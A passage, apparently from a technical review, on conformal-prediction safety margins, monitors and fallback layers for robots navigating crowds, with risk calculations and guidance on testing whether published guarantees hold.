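The egocentric robot clearly did better in the first and third scenes, where it was both faster and less often too close to people. In the university scene, the most crowded, it was the only robot to reach its goal, but it drove into the middle of the crowd and was temporarily trapped there. In the ETH scene, it never reached its goal before the time limit. Shin and colleagues explain that many people in that recording first appear near the centre, sometimes right beside the robot, which makes the egocentric score jump.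 They expect this to be rare in practice, though a person stepping out of a doorway would have the same effect. Each scene had only three runs, except the university scene, which had one, so small differences mean little.

The smaller margins also come with a weaker theorem. Each of the nine first moves has its own prediction region, which may miss 10% of the time. In the worst case, the misses never coincide and the robot always picks the move whose region is about to miss. The theorem therefore guarantees a safe distance in only 1 − 9 × 0.1 = 10% of steps in the long run, and only if the planner always finds a path. A 90% guarantee would require each region to miss at most 1.1% of the time, which would undo some of the reduction in margins. The measured results are far better than the bound, probably because the nine positions are close together and their misses overlap.

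An engineer can avoid the factor of nine with a score that works for all positions at once. This score is the largest distance from any actual person to the nearest predicted person. If it is below the margin, no position is closer to a real person than the margin allows for. The score still includes errors at the far end of the hall, but a harmless mix-up in which two people swap places does not affect it. Shin, Ra and Yang (2026) also bound the errors over a whole field instead of at separate positions. They report that their controller reached goals where egocentric margins became too conservative or required too much computation, including in a simulation of a drone among up to 280 moving obstacles.

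#### Context, direction and repeated views

A context-dependent margin can be narrow where errors are small. The learned margins of Kumar and colleagues helped most in the narrowest of their five simulated environments. The robot succeeded in 89.6% of trials there with learned margins and 85.2% with a single conformal margin, and its paths were 7% and 15% longer, respectively, than those of a planner with no margin. In the shopping mall, the success rates were 90.4% and 86.8%, and the paths were 4% and 9% longer.

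The caution required also depends on the direction of the errors, because a circular region has to be as wide as the largest error in any direction. If forecasts are wrong by up to 0.9 metres along a person's walking direction but only 0.4 metres sideways, an ellipse can leave the robot room to pass beside the person where a circle would not. *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* uses ellipses in crowds and adjusts their shape separately from their size. *Safety Beyond the Training Data* (2026) uses ellipses that vary with the robot's state to cover errors in a learned model of the robot's motion. In ten simulated runs of a car on a surface with changing friction, the controller failed twice with no margin, once with a fixed ball and never with the ellipses. The difference between the ball and the ellipses is one failure in ten runs, which could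 easily be chance.

Repeated views of furniture let the robot be less cautious without a new score. If three views place the near side of a chair 10 centimetres too far out, 30 centimetres too far in and 60 centimetres too far in, the 0.73-metre inflation from *Perceive With Confidence* gives boxes that extend 83, 43 and 13 centimetres beyond the real chair. The robot only has to avoid the area inside all three boxes, so the margin falls to 13 centimetres. Combining the boxes this way keeps the guarantee only because the inflation covers all viewpoints jointly.

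### Choosing a method from the available data

An engineer can usually narrow the choice by working through the following steps in order.

1. Write down the claim and count the examples that match it. A claim about new buildings needs a count of buildings, and a claim about new missions in the same building needs a count of missions. If a 10% failure rate is acceptable and there are fewer than nine examples, or 29 for a promise about the set in hand, collect more before choosing a method.
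2. If the examples come from the deployment site and conditions there are stable, use the plain rule. If the same environments must also serve to choose between policies, use PAC-Bayes.
3. Check whether the robot's own behaviour changes the data. For static obstacles, calibrate over every viewpoint. For people, use updates with a sensitivity limit only if someone can defend the limit.
4. If conditions will differ in a known way, use the narrowest description that fits. Known frequencies, such as the share of night missions, call for reweighting. A limit on how much errors can grow is an amount to add to the margin. A share of completely unfamiliar episodes comes out of the failure probability, and has to be smaller than it.
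5. If nobody can defend a radius but the robot sees its forecast errors within a second or so, use an adaptive margin, starting from a calibrated one. The client then has to accept a long-run average in place of a promise about the next mission.
6. If errors become visible only in a collision, use a monitor and a fallback. A limit on missed faults requires recorded faults of the same kind, at least 19 for a 5% limit. Without them, the engineer can limit only the false alarms.
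7. Compare the resulting margin with the narrowest gap the robot has to pass. If the margin is too wide, look first at which episodes produced the largest scores. They may contain harmless errors that a better score would ignore, or a situation that needs its own margin. Any new score or category needs fresh calibration data, because choosing it on the old scores would break the guarantee.

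## Combining both kinds of guarantee in one stack

An engineer can combine several of these methods on one robot. A margin calibrated at the deployment site gives an in-distribution guarantee for ordinary missions, and further layers handle missions that differ from them. The design builds on the Simplex architecture, which *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes as a high-performance controller paired with a verified baseline controller that takes over in dangerous situations.

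### Five layers and what each leaves uncovered

| Layer | What it receives | What it promises | What it leaves to the next layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated margin | Forecasts, and scores from familiar episodes | The chosen coverage in familiar missions | Missions unlike the calibration episodes |
| Allowance for a stated shift | A radius | The chosen coverage for every shift within the radius | Larger shifts, and kinds of shift that the radius does not describe |
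| Online adjustment | The errors of past forecasts | A long-run share of misses | The first misses after a change, and people the robot never detected |
| Monitor | An anomaly score | A limit on false alarms, and on misses for recorded kinds of fault | A robot that still needs a safe action |
| Fallback | The alarm, and the sensors that still work | A safe state, if its own assumptions hold | An unfinished mission, which goes to a human operator |

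The first three layers all set the same margin, so the engineer must decide how to combine them. One cautious rule is to start from the calibrated margin plus the allowance and let the online adjustment only widen it. In the update rule of Gibbs and Candès, this means capping the working level at its starting value. Their limit on the number of misses still holds, because the cap can only make margins wider. The cap keeps a long quiet period from shrinking the margin to almost nothing, but it also prevents the robot from using a margin narrower than the starting one when people are easier to predict than in the calibration set.

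The last layer can keep the robot safe but still make the mission fail. For example, a delivery robot that stops safely at every alarm may run out of battery before it arrives. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* checks whether a command leaves the rest of the mission feasible, including the remaining checkpoints and budget. It notes that work on runtime filtering has concentrated on local safety, such as avoiding collisions.

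### Adding up the risk

Suppose 5% of missions occur in shifted conditions. In familiar conditions, the calibrated system collides in at most 2% of missions and the monitor raises a false alarm in 5%. The monitor misses 20% of the shifted missions, counting alarms that come too late, and the robot collides in 1% of missions where the fallback takes over. In the worst case, every shifted mission the monitor misses ends in a collision. The last column assumes instead that a robust margin limits collisions to 10% of those missions.

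| Kind of mission | Calculation | Every missed shift ends in a collision | Robust margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, collision under normal control | 95% × 2% | 1.90% | 1.90% |
| Familiar, false alarm, collision in fallback | 95% × 5% × 1% | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Shifted, alarm, collision in fallback | 5% × 80% × 1% | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| Shifted, no alarm in time, collision | 5% × 20% × 100% or 10% | 1.00% | 0.10% |
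| Total | | 2.99% | 2.09% |

The 2% limit is an average over all familiar missions, including the 5% in which the fallback takes over. Every one of those collisions could occur in a mission without an alarm, so it would be wrong to multiply the first row by another 95% to account for the fallback. For familiar missions without an alarm, the limit rises to 2%/0.95, or about 2.1%.

The same effect is much larger for the robust margin. A robust guarantee normally limits collisions over all shifted missions, and only a fifth of these are missed. If the margin may fail in 10% of shifted missions and all the failures occur in missed missions, half of the missed missions end in a collision. The last row is then 0.5%, and the total is 2.5%. To prove the 2.1% from the robust margin alone, the engineer would need a margin that fails in at most 2% of shifted missions.

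Only two of the numbers are guarantees in the usual sense. The 2% follows either from calibration on whole episodes, if the planner always finds a path, or from a PAC-Bayes certificate for the whole policy. The 5% false-alarm rate follows from the conformal rule. If each holds with 95% confidence over the calibration data, both hold together with at least 90% confidence.

The 20% is a guarantee only for the kinds of fault the engineer has recorded, and an estimate for everything else. The 1% depends on the assumptions behind the fallback, and test runs in familiar conditions do not show that it holds in shifted ones. The 10% holds only for shifts within the radius. The share of shifted missions is always an estimate, because no calibration set shows how often conditions will change.

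Without a robust margin, increasing the share of shifted missions from 5% to 10% raises the total from 3.0% to 3.9%, while the total with the margin stays at 2.1%. On a day when every mission is shifted, for example after a move to another building, the total is 20.8% without the margin and 2.8% with it. A client told only the 3.0% average would not expect a day at 20.8%.

False alarms hardly affect the collision risk, but they interrupt 4.75% of all missions. Justified alarms interrupt another 4%.

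### How combinations fail

#### Several layers depend on the same sensor

Glare from low sun can wash out a camera image so that the detector misses a person. The robot then has no forecast for that person to put a margin around, and no forecast error for adjusting the margin. An autoencoder may reconstruct the washed-out image easily, so that the monitor raises no alarm. If the fallback also relies on the camera, this one fault disables all five layers.

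Multiplying the failure rates of two safeguards understates the risk that both fail if their failures share a cause. If a margin fails in 10% of shifted missions and a monitor in 20%, both fail in 2% if the failures are independent, but in up to 10% if they have the same cause. Adding the rates gives a cautious upper bound that holds for any correlation. The bound Guo and colleagues prove for *CoCoNav* is such a sum.

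The fallback plans of Sinha and colleagues reduce the dependence because they don't use the perception network. For example, a drone that loses its vision can still measure its orientation and velocity. In their system-level paper, Sinha and colleagues also raise the open question of whether a robot's monitor can use sensor information from the whole stack to detect a coming failure. Comparing the camera with a laser scanner would detect the blinded camera, but not a glass wall that both sensors miss.

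#### A new margin changes the calibrated policy

Changing one layer changes how the robot behaves, so the data behind the other layers may no longer fit. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026) reports an example in which a filter corrects the commands of a fixed policy for adaptive cruise control. With a fixed margin, 149 of 180 episodes were safe. With margins that also depended on a threshold calibrated over episodes, 170 were safe. Both versions used the emergency fallback in 1.4% of steps. The paper calls the better result a diagnostic, not a guarantee, because the new margins changed the closed-loop policy. It also notes that the emergency fallback can violate the required margin.

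*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) calibrates twice. A learned function estimates how safe the system would be if a backup policy took over now. The first calibration measures how much this function overestimates safety, and the result determines when the system switches to the backup policy. The second runs the complete system and bounds its failure rate over whole trajectories, which covers the effects of switching because the calibration trajectories include them. The bound holds even if the backup policy is unsafe in some states, but only for the distribution of those trajectories.

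*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) states that the conformal guarantee for its monitor requires calibration and test trajectories to be independent draws from the same closed-loop distribution. To meet this requirement, Sinha and colleagues record calibration runs with the planner they will deploy and a supervisor that has access to the true perception error. The supervisor triggers the fallback at the first fault, so until then the robot behaves as it will in deployment, except when the deployed monitor raises a false alarm.

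This suggests fixing the predictor, margin, planner and fallback first, then setting the alarm threshold using runs of that system, and finally certifying the whole stack on new runs. Changing the margin or planner later means repeating the last two steps.

#### Frequent switching leads to new situations

A robot that stops for a false alarm has to start again from a standstill, perhaps in the middle of a corridor with people walking around it. Few calibration episodes will contain this situation, so the predictor may be less accurate there, which can trigger another alarm. People may also start to step in front of a robot that keeps stopping.

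The system of Sinha and colleagues never returns to normal operation after an alarm. This avoids restarts, but it also means that every false alarm ends the mission. A less drastic remedy is to keep the fallback active until the anomaly score has stayed well below the threshold for some time. Restarts still occur with this approach, so the certification runs should include them.

### An alarm based on disagreement

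Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager, in *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles*, built a complete system from an alarm and two controllers. In their simulation, a car approaches a pedestrian crossing the road. Ten small neural networks each predict the pedestrian's next position from the previous 14, and the car uses their average as its forecast.

The alarm signal measures how much the networks' predictions differ. The system computes the covariance matrix of the ten predictions and takes its largest eigenvalue, which is the variance in the direction where the predictions differ most. The networks learned from the same data, so their predictions tend to be similar for familiar movements and may differ for unfamiliar ones. But the networks can all make the same error, in which case the signal stays low.

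The team sampled the disagreement at one random moment in each of 100 recorded crossings and set the threshold at the 97th-smallest value. The conformal rule then gives a false-alarm rate of 4/101, or about 4%, for a single check. The car checks and replans every five time steps, or about every 0.2 seconds.

- If the disagreement is below the threshold, a model predictive controller keeps clear of the forecast positions.
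- If it is above the threshold, the controller keeps clear of every point the pedestrian could reach at a maximum speed of 4.5 metres per second. One second ahead, this is a circle 9 metres wide on a road 7.2 metres wide.

The car returns to the first mode as soon as the disagreement falls. The team ran ten simulations with normal pedestrians and ten in which the pedestrian turned after 1.3 seconds and ran straight at the car.

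| Controller | Passed a normal pedestrian | Hit by the running pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast only | 70% | In some runs |
| Conformal margin of Lindemann and colleagues | 60% | In some runs |
| Reachable area only | Never reached the goal | Never |
| Switching between forecast and reachable area | 60% | Never |

The switching controller kept most of the efficiency of the first controller and all of the safety of the third. However, ten runs per condition are too few to establish a low collision rate. The monitor raised false alarms in 12 of 270 checks (4.4%). After the pedestrian's behaviour changed, it raised an alarm in 210 of 230 checks.

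All 20 misses came in the first two checks after the change, probably because most of the 14 positions in the input were still from normal walking. During those 0.4 seconds, a car at its starting speed of 10 metres per second and a pedestrian running towards it get about 6 metres closer. In the simulation, they were still more than 20 metres apart when the pedestrian turned, but the same delay could be fatal if the pedestrian were already next to the car.

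The false-alarm guarantee applies to a single check, and each normal run had 27. If checks were independent, a 4% false-alarm rate per check would produce at least one false alarm in about two thirds of runs. False alarms tend to cluster, so the real share is probably lower. Still, guaranteeing the 5% per mission used in the risk calculation would require calibrating the threshold on the highest disagreement in each episode.

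Another problem is that the 100 calibration moments come from crossings whose other moments were used to train the networks. The networks may therefore agree more on these moments than on a new pedestrian's movements, which would make the threshold too low. The measured 4.4% suggests that the effect was small, but all 270 checks came from only ten pedestrians. In another test, with Trajectron++, a larger predictor for traffic scenes, Contreras and colleagues avoided the problem by setting aside 100 whole scenes for calibration.

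After the switch, safety depends on the maximum speed, the model of the car's motion and the existence of a plan that avoids the reachable area, and no longer on conformal prediction. The normal controller does not ensure that such a plan exists, whereas the planner of Sinha and colleagues checks for one at every step. The simulated car can reverse faster than the pedestrian can run, but an indoor robot that drives at 1.5 metres per second cannot outrun a running person, so there may be no plan that satisfies the constraint when someone is already nearby. Such a robot needs a weaker guarantee, for example that it will be standing still if someone runs into it.

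### Matching the response to the alarm

A monitor that locates the problem allows a milder response than switching controllers. Pohland and Tomlin extend their competence score from whole images to regions. The system divides each camera image into segments, hides one segment at a time and uses a second network to fill it in. A large error in the filled-in part indicates an unfamiliar region. Together, the errors map where the perception model is likely to be reliable.

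The planner can use this map in two ways. The simpler is to back up slightly and turn away from a nearby unfamiliar region. It can also project many candidate paths onto the map, discard those that cross a region scoring below the threshold, and choose the best of the rest. The team tested six versions in 50 simulated runs each, ten in each of five lunar scenes.

| Scores used | Response | Reached the goal in time | Runs with a collision |
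|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 62% | 70% |
| Whole image | Back up and turn | 10% | 4% |
| Regions | Back up and turn | 90% | 10% |
| Regions | Choose another path | 88% | 8% |
| Both | Back up and turn | 88% | 2% |
| Both | Choose another path | 100% | 4% |

Reacting to the whole image prevented most collisions, but the robot failed to finish nine runs in ten. In the best version, the robot used the map only when the whole-image score was low, and it reached the goal every time. The difference between 2% and 4% is a single run.

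The threshold in this system limits an estimated probability of error, so it gives no conformal guarantee for an episode. Pohland and Tomlin report that the robot still hit obstacles outside its narrow field of view because it did not remember unfamiliar regions it had seen earlier. The map also helps only if the cause of the unfamiliarity is in one part of the image. Dust on the lens would affect every path equally, so the robot would need a general fallback.

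Some newer systems choose the fallback during the mission. The review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes two that use large pre-trained models. AESOP compares the current situation with earlier experience, then uses a language model to select a fallback. FORTRESS generates new fallback plans and accepts one if it stays away from known failure states. Both systems give a robot more options than stopping, but a plan can stay away from every known failure state and still be dangerous in a way nobody has recorded.

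### One robust margin or a tight margin with switching

The numbers from the risk calculation also allow a comparison of designs. Here, the robust margin limits collisions to 10% over all shifted missions.

| Design | Total collision risk at most |
|---|---|
| Tight margin only | 6.9% |
| Tight margin, monitor and fallback | 3.0% |
| Robust margin only | 2.4% |
| Robust margin, monitor and fallback | 2.5% |

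Adding a monitor to the robust margin slightly raises the provable limit on collision risk, because the proof must cover the worst case, in which the monitor catches only harmless shifts and the fallback causes collisions of its own. If the monitor catches dangerous and harmless shifts equally often, the risk falls to 2.1%.

A single robust margin is already in place when conditions change, so there is no detection delay, missed alarm or restart. The policy stays the same, so the engineer can run the closed-loop calibration on the policy that will be deployed. The wider margin probably also reduces collisions in familiar missions. This design suits a robot that works close to people or has no safe way to stop.

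The drawback is that the margin lengthens every mission. Suppose it makes each mission 10% longer, while each alarm adds, on average, the time of one whole mission. If alarms occur in 8.75% of missions, switching adds 8.75% to the average mission time, slightly less than the margin does. If the margin adds only 5%, the margin is the better choice. A wide margin can also close a passage, as in the earlier example of a two-metre gap.

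Switching is also the only option for shifts that no finite margin covers, such as a failed camera. Sinha and colleagues also argue that because learned components work well most of the time, the robot should rely on them and keep the fallback for rare failures. They criticise safety filters that constantly limit a learned controller to what a backup without learned models could handle. Their own planner still gives up some speed in every mission because it has to keep the fallback within reach.

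The two designs work best against different shifts. A monitor could easily miss a knocked camera that adds 10 centimetres to every error, but widening the margin by 10 centimetres covers it. Heavy rain may produce errors of several metres, which are too large to cover but fairly easy to detect. An engineer can therefore test the monitor on increasingly strong versions of a recorded shift, find the strength at which it detects them reliably and in time, and choose a radius that covers all weaker versions. If the resulting margin is too wide for the building, the remaining options are a better monitor, a lower speed or a smaller area of operation.

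## Testing whether a guarantee holds

The proofs behind these designs all depend on assumptions about the data, the planner or the size of the shift, and the finished robot may not meet them. The engineer therefore has to test the guarantee on new episodes. A careless test can make a weak guarantee look strong, so it helps to decide on the procedure before the first run.

1. Write down the promise and its unit, for example "the robot collides in at most 1% of deliveries in this hospital". If the promise is about new hospitals, the unit is a hospital.
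2. Fix the test distribution with a rule for drawing routes, times of day and crowd levels, and keep to the rule when it produces awkward cases.
3. Freeze the networks, margins, alarm thresholds and radius.
4. Choose the number of episodes and define a failure. If a supervisor stops the robot just before it hits someone, that counts as a collision.
5. Run fresh episodes that played no part in training, calibration or the choice of method. Report coverage, collisions, completion and delay separately, each as a share or average over all the episodes that started.

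The number of episodes has to stay fixed throughout the test because an engineer who restarts the count after each collision will eventually get a long run of collision-free episodes from almost any robot.

### What a number of episodes can prove

In the hardware trials of *Perceive With Confidence*, 27 of 30 runs were free of collisions, compared with a guaranteed rate of 85%. The exact 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 73% to 98%, so the trials neither confirm nor refute the guarantee. At 95% confidence, 29 or more collision-free runs out of 30 would support the guarantee, and 21 or fewer would refute it.

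Small tests are better at exposing large failures. In the same trials, the averaged calibration succeeded in about half the runs. For 15 successes in 30 runs, the interval is 31% to 69%, well below 85%.

The table shows how many episodes it takes to support a limit on the collision rate at 95% confidence.

| Claimed collision rate below | No collision | One collision | Two collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
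| 10% | 29 episodes | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

A robot whose true collision rate is only just within the claimed limit will almost always fail such a test. If the true rate is 0.5%, half the claimed limit, the robot has only a 22% chance of passing by completing 299 episodes without a collision. Planning for 628 episodes and allowing two collisions raises the chance of passing to 39%. To have a 75% chance of passing the 299-episode test, the robot needs a true rate of about 0.1%.

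Comparing two conditions takes fewer episodes if the engineer runs the same ones in both. Suppose a robot drives 100 episodes in normal light and repeats them in dim light. It collides under both conditions in nine episodes, only in normal light in one, and only in dim light in eight. The collision rates are therefore 10% and 17%, a difference that could easily arise by chance if the two sets of episodes were unrelated. With matched episodes, the engineer can compare just the nine whose outcomes changed. If the light had no effect, a split at least as uneven as eight to one would occur in about 4% of tests. *MESA* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, pairs shifted tasks with unshifted counterparts in a similar way and reports a 95% interval for each success rate.

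A plain conformal guarantee is an average over calibration sets, so coverage with any one set can fall below the target. With 99 calibration scores and a 95% target, about one set in six gives a threshold whose true coverage is below 93%, so a long test that measures 93% doesn't contradict the theorem. To check the theorem, or the code that implements it, the engineer can split a pool of episodes at random many times, calibrate on one part each time, and average the coverage on the other. To approve a particular robot, the engineer tests the threshold that the robot will use.

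### Many runs in few places

Suppose a robot drives 30 episodes in each of ten rooms and always collides in two of them, perhaps because both have glass doors. The collision rate is 60 in 300, or 20%. If the 300 episodes were independent, the 95% interval would be about 16% to 25%. But a claim about new rooms rests on a sample of only ten rooms, two of them with collisions, so the interval is about 3% to 56%. Running another 30 episodes in each room would hardly narrow this interval.

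Published tests often have many more runs than places. DynBench, the benchmark introduced in *FLUX* (2026), has 600 evaluation episodes in six simulated scenes. Even if those scenes were a random sample of the buildings of interest, success in all six would support only the claim that the robot does well in at least 61% of such buildings. In *Diffusion ReRoll* (2026), a wheeled robot drives new layouts of the same course, with unseen objects and dimmer light. Each trained network attempts the circuit three times in each direction. Three successes in three attempts support only the claim that the true success rate is at least 37%.

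That experiment also trains each method three times from different random seeds, which tests the training method more than any one robot. Performance can vary widely between seeds. When Yao and colleagues tested the earlier policy CrowdNav++ among groups of pedestrians, its success rate averaged 82%, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points between training seeds. A company should test the specific trained network it will deploy.

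### Why safety is weak evidence for coverage

A robot that replans can avoid collisions even after its predicted regions have failed, as in the experiments of Rahaman and colleagues. A robot that hardly moves is also safe, as happened in head-on encounters when the robot used the fixed margin of Gonzales and colleagues.

Suppose coverage has fallen from the guaranteed 95% to 80%, and one miss in 20 leads to a collision. The collision rate is then 1%, so a test of 100 episodes has a 37% chance of containing no collisions. An engineer who measures coverage will almost certainly notice the drop, because the same 100 episodes contain about 20 misses instead of five. Collisions may appear later, when the robot is in a corridor too narrow for it to swerve.

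To measure coverage, an engineer needs a record of where people were that doesn't depend on the robot's own detector, such as motion capture or hand-labelled video. In simulation, the engineer can also have the robot follow its first plan without replanning, as Rahaman and colleagues did, so that failed predictions are more likely to end in collisions.

Completion and delay also need separate figures. *PopNavShift* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared three controllers in 2,496 simulated runs each. The reactive controller avoids people only when a conflict is close, the yielding controller pulls aside and waits, and Robot-ORCA is designed on the assumption that the robot and the person will both give way. Added delay is the extra time a simulated pedestrian takes compared with the same episode without a robot.

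| Outcome | Reactive | Early yielding | Robot-ORCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 90.3% | 81.5% | 87.8% |
| Hit a pedestrian | 2.6% | 5.4% | 2.1% |
| Hit a wall or obstacle | 0.1% | 0.0% | 7.1% |
| Ran out of time | 7.0% | 13.0% | 3.1% |
| Robot's travel time | 22.9 s | 28.4 s | 24.2 s |
| Average delay added per pedestrian | 1.25 s | 1.06 s | 0.65 s |

Robot-ORCA has the fewest collisions with pedestrians but the most collisions overall, at about 9%. The yielding controller hit the most pedestrians and ran out of time most often, although it seems the most considerate in theory. A reader who saw only one row would probably choose the wrong controller for some purpose.

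### Choosing the test shifts

A guarantee with a stated radius needs tests inside the radius, at its edge and beyond it. If the margin allows for every error to grow by up to 20 centimetres, the engineer can replay recorded episodes with camera offsets that add 10, 20 and 40 centimetres to the error. The promised coverage has to hold at 10 and 20 centimetres. It may fail at 40, where the engineer should measure how steeply it falls and whether the monitor raises an alarm in time. Nobody controls the offset in field tests, so the engineer has to check whether any matched score has risen by more than 20 centimetres.

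A guarantee with a total variation radius of 5% already allows for the worst outcome in every changed episode, so running many of them adds little. It is more useful to check whether changed episodes make up no more than 5% of missions at the new site, and whether the remaining missions still resemble the calibration set. If the engineer can recognise a changed episode, 59 missions in a row without one would support the 5% limit.

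A new condition tests the margin only if it makes errors larger. Some new conditions are easier than the training ones, as the social force model was in the tests by Yao and colleagues. Reporting the scores before and after the shift lets readers see whether the new condition was harder.

Test results can also depend on when the conditions change. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), another benchmark for robot arms, separates shifts set before an episode from changes during it. An adaptive margin may catch up with a constant shift after a few misses, then have good average coverage for the rest of the run. To test the margin before it has adapted, the engineer should change the conditions mid-mission and report coverage separately for the first seconds afterwards.

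Some test shifts should not influence the design, and ideally someone outside the team chooses them. The environments that Rahaman and colleagues left out of training are a fair test of intermediate conditions, but they provide little evidence about kinds of change that the training environments don't contain.

### Navigation benchmarks with shifted conditions

In 2022, Sinha and colleagues called for shared benchmarks with held-out conditions that resemble the failures of a mature robot. Several benchmarks and experiments from 2026 partly meet this need, but they measure how well robots perform and don't test statistical guarantees.

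*NavTrust* (Jiang, Chaudhary et al., 2026) tested seven navigation systems in simulated buildings absent from training and compared each episode with a corrupted copy. The corruptions included eight camera faults, such as blur and lens flare, four depth-sensor faults and, for the systems that follow written routes, changes to the instructions. Random noise in the depth readings cut the success rates of L3MVN and VLFM from 50% to 2% and 0%, respectively, while two other systems lost 3 and 6 percentage points.

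VLFM was the most robust system under the camera faults, keeping 94% of its normal success on average, but it failed completely with a noisy depth sensor. An engineer who had tested only the camera faults would have chosen VLFM without finding that failure.

Jiang and colleagues then trained one system, ETPNav, on corrupted images, and it kept 89% to 94% of its normal success under the camera faults. The training used the same kinds of fault as the test, and one version trained most on the faults that had reduced performance the most in an earlier evaluation. The result shows that a team can prepare a robot for faults it has listed, but not how the robot would cope with other faults.

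Even a simple change of appearance can lower navigation success. *Robust Scene Transfer for PointGoal Navigation via Privileged Sensor Guided Contrastive Learning* (2026) replaced the floor and background with two plain colours and left the geometry unchanged. The success rates of all the baseline methods fell by 35% to 55%, and methods with similar success in training differed widely after the change.

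Other tests change how the pedestrians behave. *Advantage-Driven Explicit Memory for Social Navigation* (2026) creates its out-of-distribution crowds partly by adding very slow and very fast walkers. Tan and colleagues replayed 312 episodes with eight pedestrian populations, including cautious people, people with limited mobility and people in a hurry. In one test, they changed only the time pressure on the same 202 simulated people. This reversed the ranking of two controllers in 8.6% of comparisons by robot travel time, but in 22.4% by average pedestrian delay. Greater time pressure reduced the delay with two of the controllers and increased it with the one that yields early.

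Engineers can use data they already have to test the prediction network under shifted conditions. *ControlledShifts* (2026) divides one collection of recorded trajectories by a chosen characteristic, then trains and validates on one part and tests on the other. Format and recording quality stay the same, so the chosen shift is the only difference. The method can't produce conditions that nobody recorded, and it doesn't test the planner.

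### Simulated shifts and field changes

In simulation, researchers can repeat an episode exactly and increase a shift step by step, but the simulator has errors of its own. *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space* (2026) describes a simulator built from recordings of people walking through 29 cities. When the original walker's path replaced the robot's, only 72% of episodes met the collision criteria. The walkers presumably collided with something in far fewer than 28% of the episodes, so most of these failures probably come from reconstruction errors or strict criteria. Replaying a path that was safe in reality is an easy way to check the simulator before interpreting a robot's collision rate.

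The populations in *PopNavShift* are also synthetic. A language model answered questions about robot encounters on behalf of 600 fictional people, and fixed formulas turned the answers into speeds and distances. Tan and colleagues warn that the results aren't estimates for real groups. The share of average-delay rankings that reversed rose from 10.5% to 35.2% with a second model of pedestrian motion. Rankings still depended on the population, but the size of the effect varied with the simulator.

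Field tests can reveal changes that nobody thought to simulate. In the real-world trials of *Can Vision Foundation Models Navigate?* (2026), the ViNT model navigated reliably when its images were perturbed, but in snow it falsely detected that it had reached the goal and stopped early. Field tests are usually small, though. Jiang and colleagues checked their simulated results with two systems in one laboratory. The failures followed the same pattern as in simulation, but such a small test provides little evidence of how often they would occur elsewhere.

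An engineer can use simulation to find how strong a known shift must be to break the guarantee, and field trials to look for kinds of shift that the simulation leaves out. Supervised missions at the deployment site, run on different days with the final navigation stack, come closest to testing what the guarantee claims.

### Faults to look for in a published claim

Each example in the table is invented, but the arithmetic shows how the fault changes the result.

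| Fault | Reported figure | What the same data support |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration on test data | 96% coverage on the 99 episodes that set the threshold | Nothing about new episodes, because the 95th-smallest score covers 95 of those 99 for any predictor |
| Frames counted as episodes | Misses in 1% of 10,000 frames, with an interval of 0.8% to 1.2% | Misses in 40% of episodes, if the 100 bad frames lie in 20 of 50 episodes |
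| Infeasible plans dropped | No collisions in 160 runs | Safe completion in at most 80% of runs, because the planner failed in 40 others |
| Radius fitted afterwards | Failures in 9% of missions at a new site, with 10% promised | Failures in 12% with the radius chosen beforehand |
| Average presented as a promise for each mission | 90% long-run coverage | Up to ten misses in every mission of 100 steps |

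Calibrating on the test data tends to produce coverage just above the target in every scene. Coverage varies more when the calibration and test data are separate, because true coverage differs from one calibration set to the next and testing adds random variation.

When a paper counts frames as episodes, its intervals are too narrow for the number of runs. Gonzales and colleagues pool time steps in their calibration, so ten interactions of 80 steps would supply 800 samples for the first margin. These samples are weighted unequally, but a reader should still count ten interactions.

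Signs of dropped plans include denominators that differ between columns and collision rates reported without completion rates. Tan and colleagues report their results both with and without the cases that some controller failed to complete. Leaving those cases out lowered the share of reversed rankings by robot travel time from 8.7% to 5.0%. Differences between populations also no longer shrank steadily as the path got wider, so the failures accounted for part of that trend.

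A robust guarantee can be made to fit any past result if its radius is large enough, so the claim needs a radius fixed before the test or, if the radius is changed later, new test episodes. A radius fitted after the test often has a suspiciously exact value, or a different value for each test condition. Results for several radii help a reader judge how much depends on the choice.

An average can hide poor performance in one condition. In *NavTrust*, L3MVN kept 56% of its normal success on average over the four depth faults, but only 4% under one of them, random noise. Similarly, a robot that collides in 0.5% of missions at each of nine sites and 10.5% at a tenth has an average collision rate of 1.5%, if every site has the same number of missions. People at the tenth site could see their higher risk only if the results were reported for each site.
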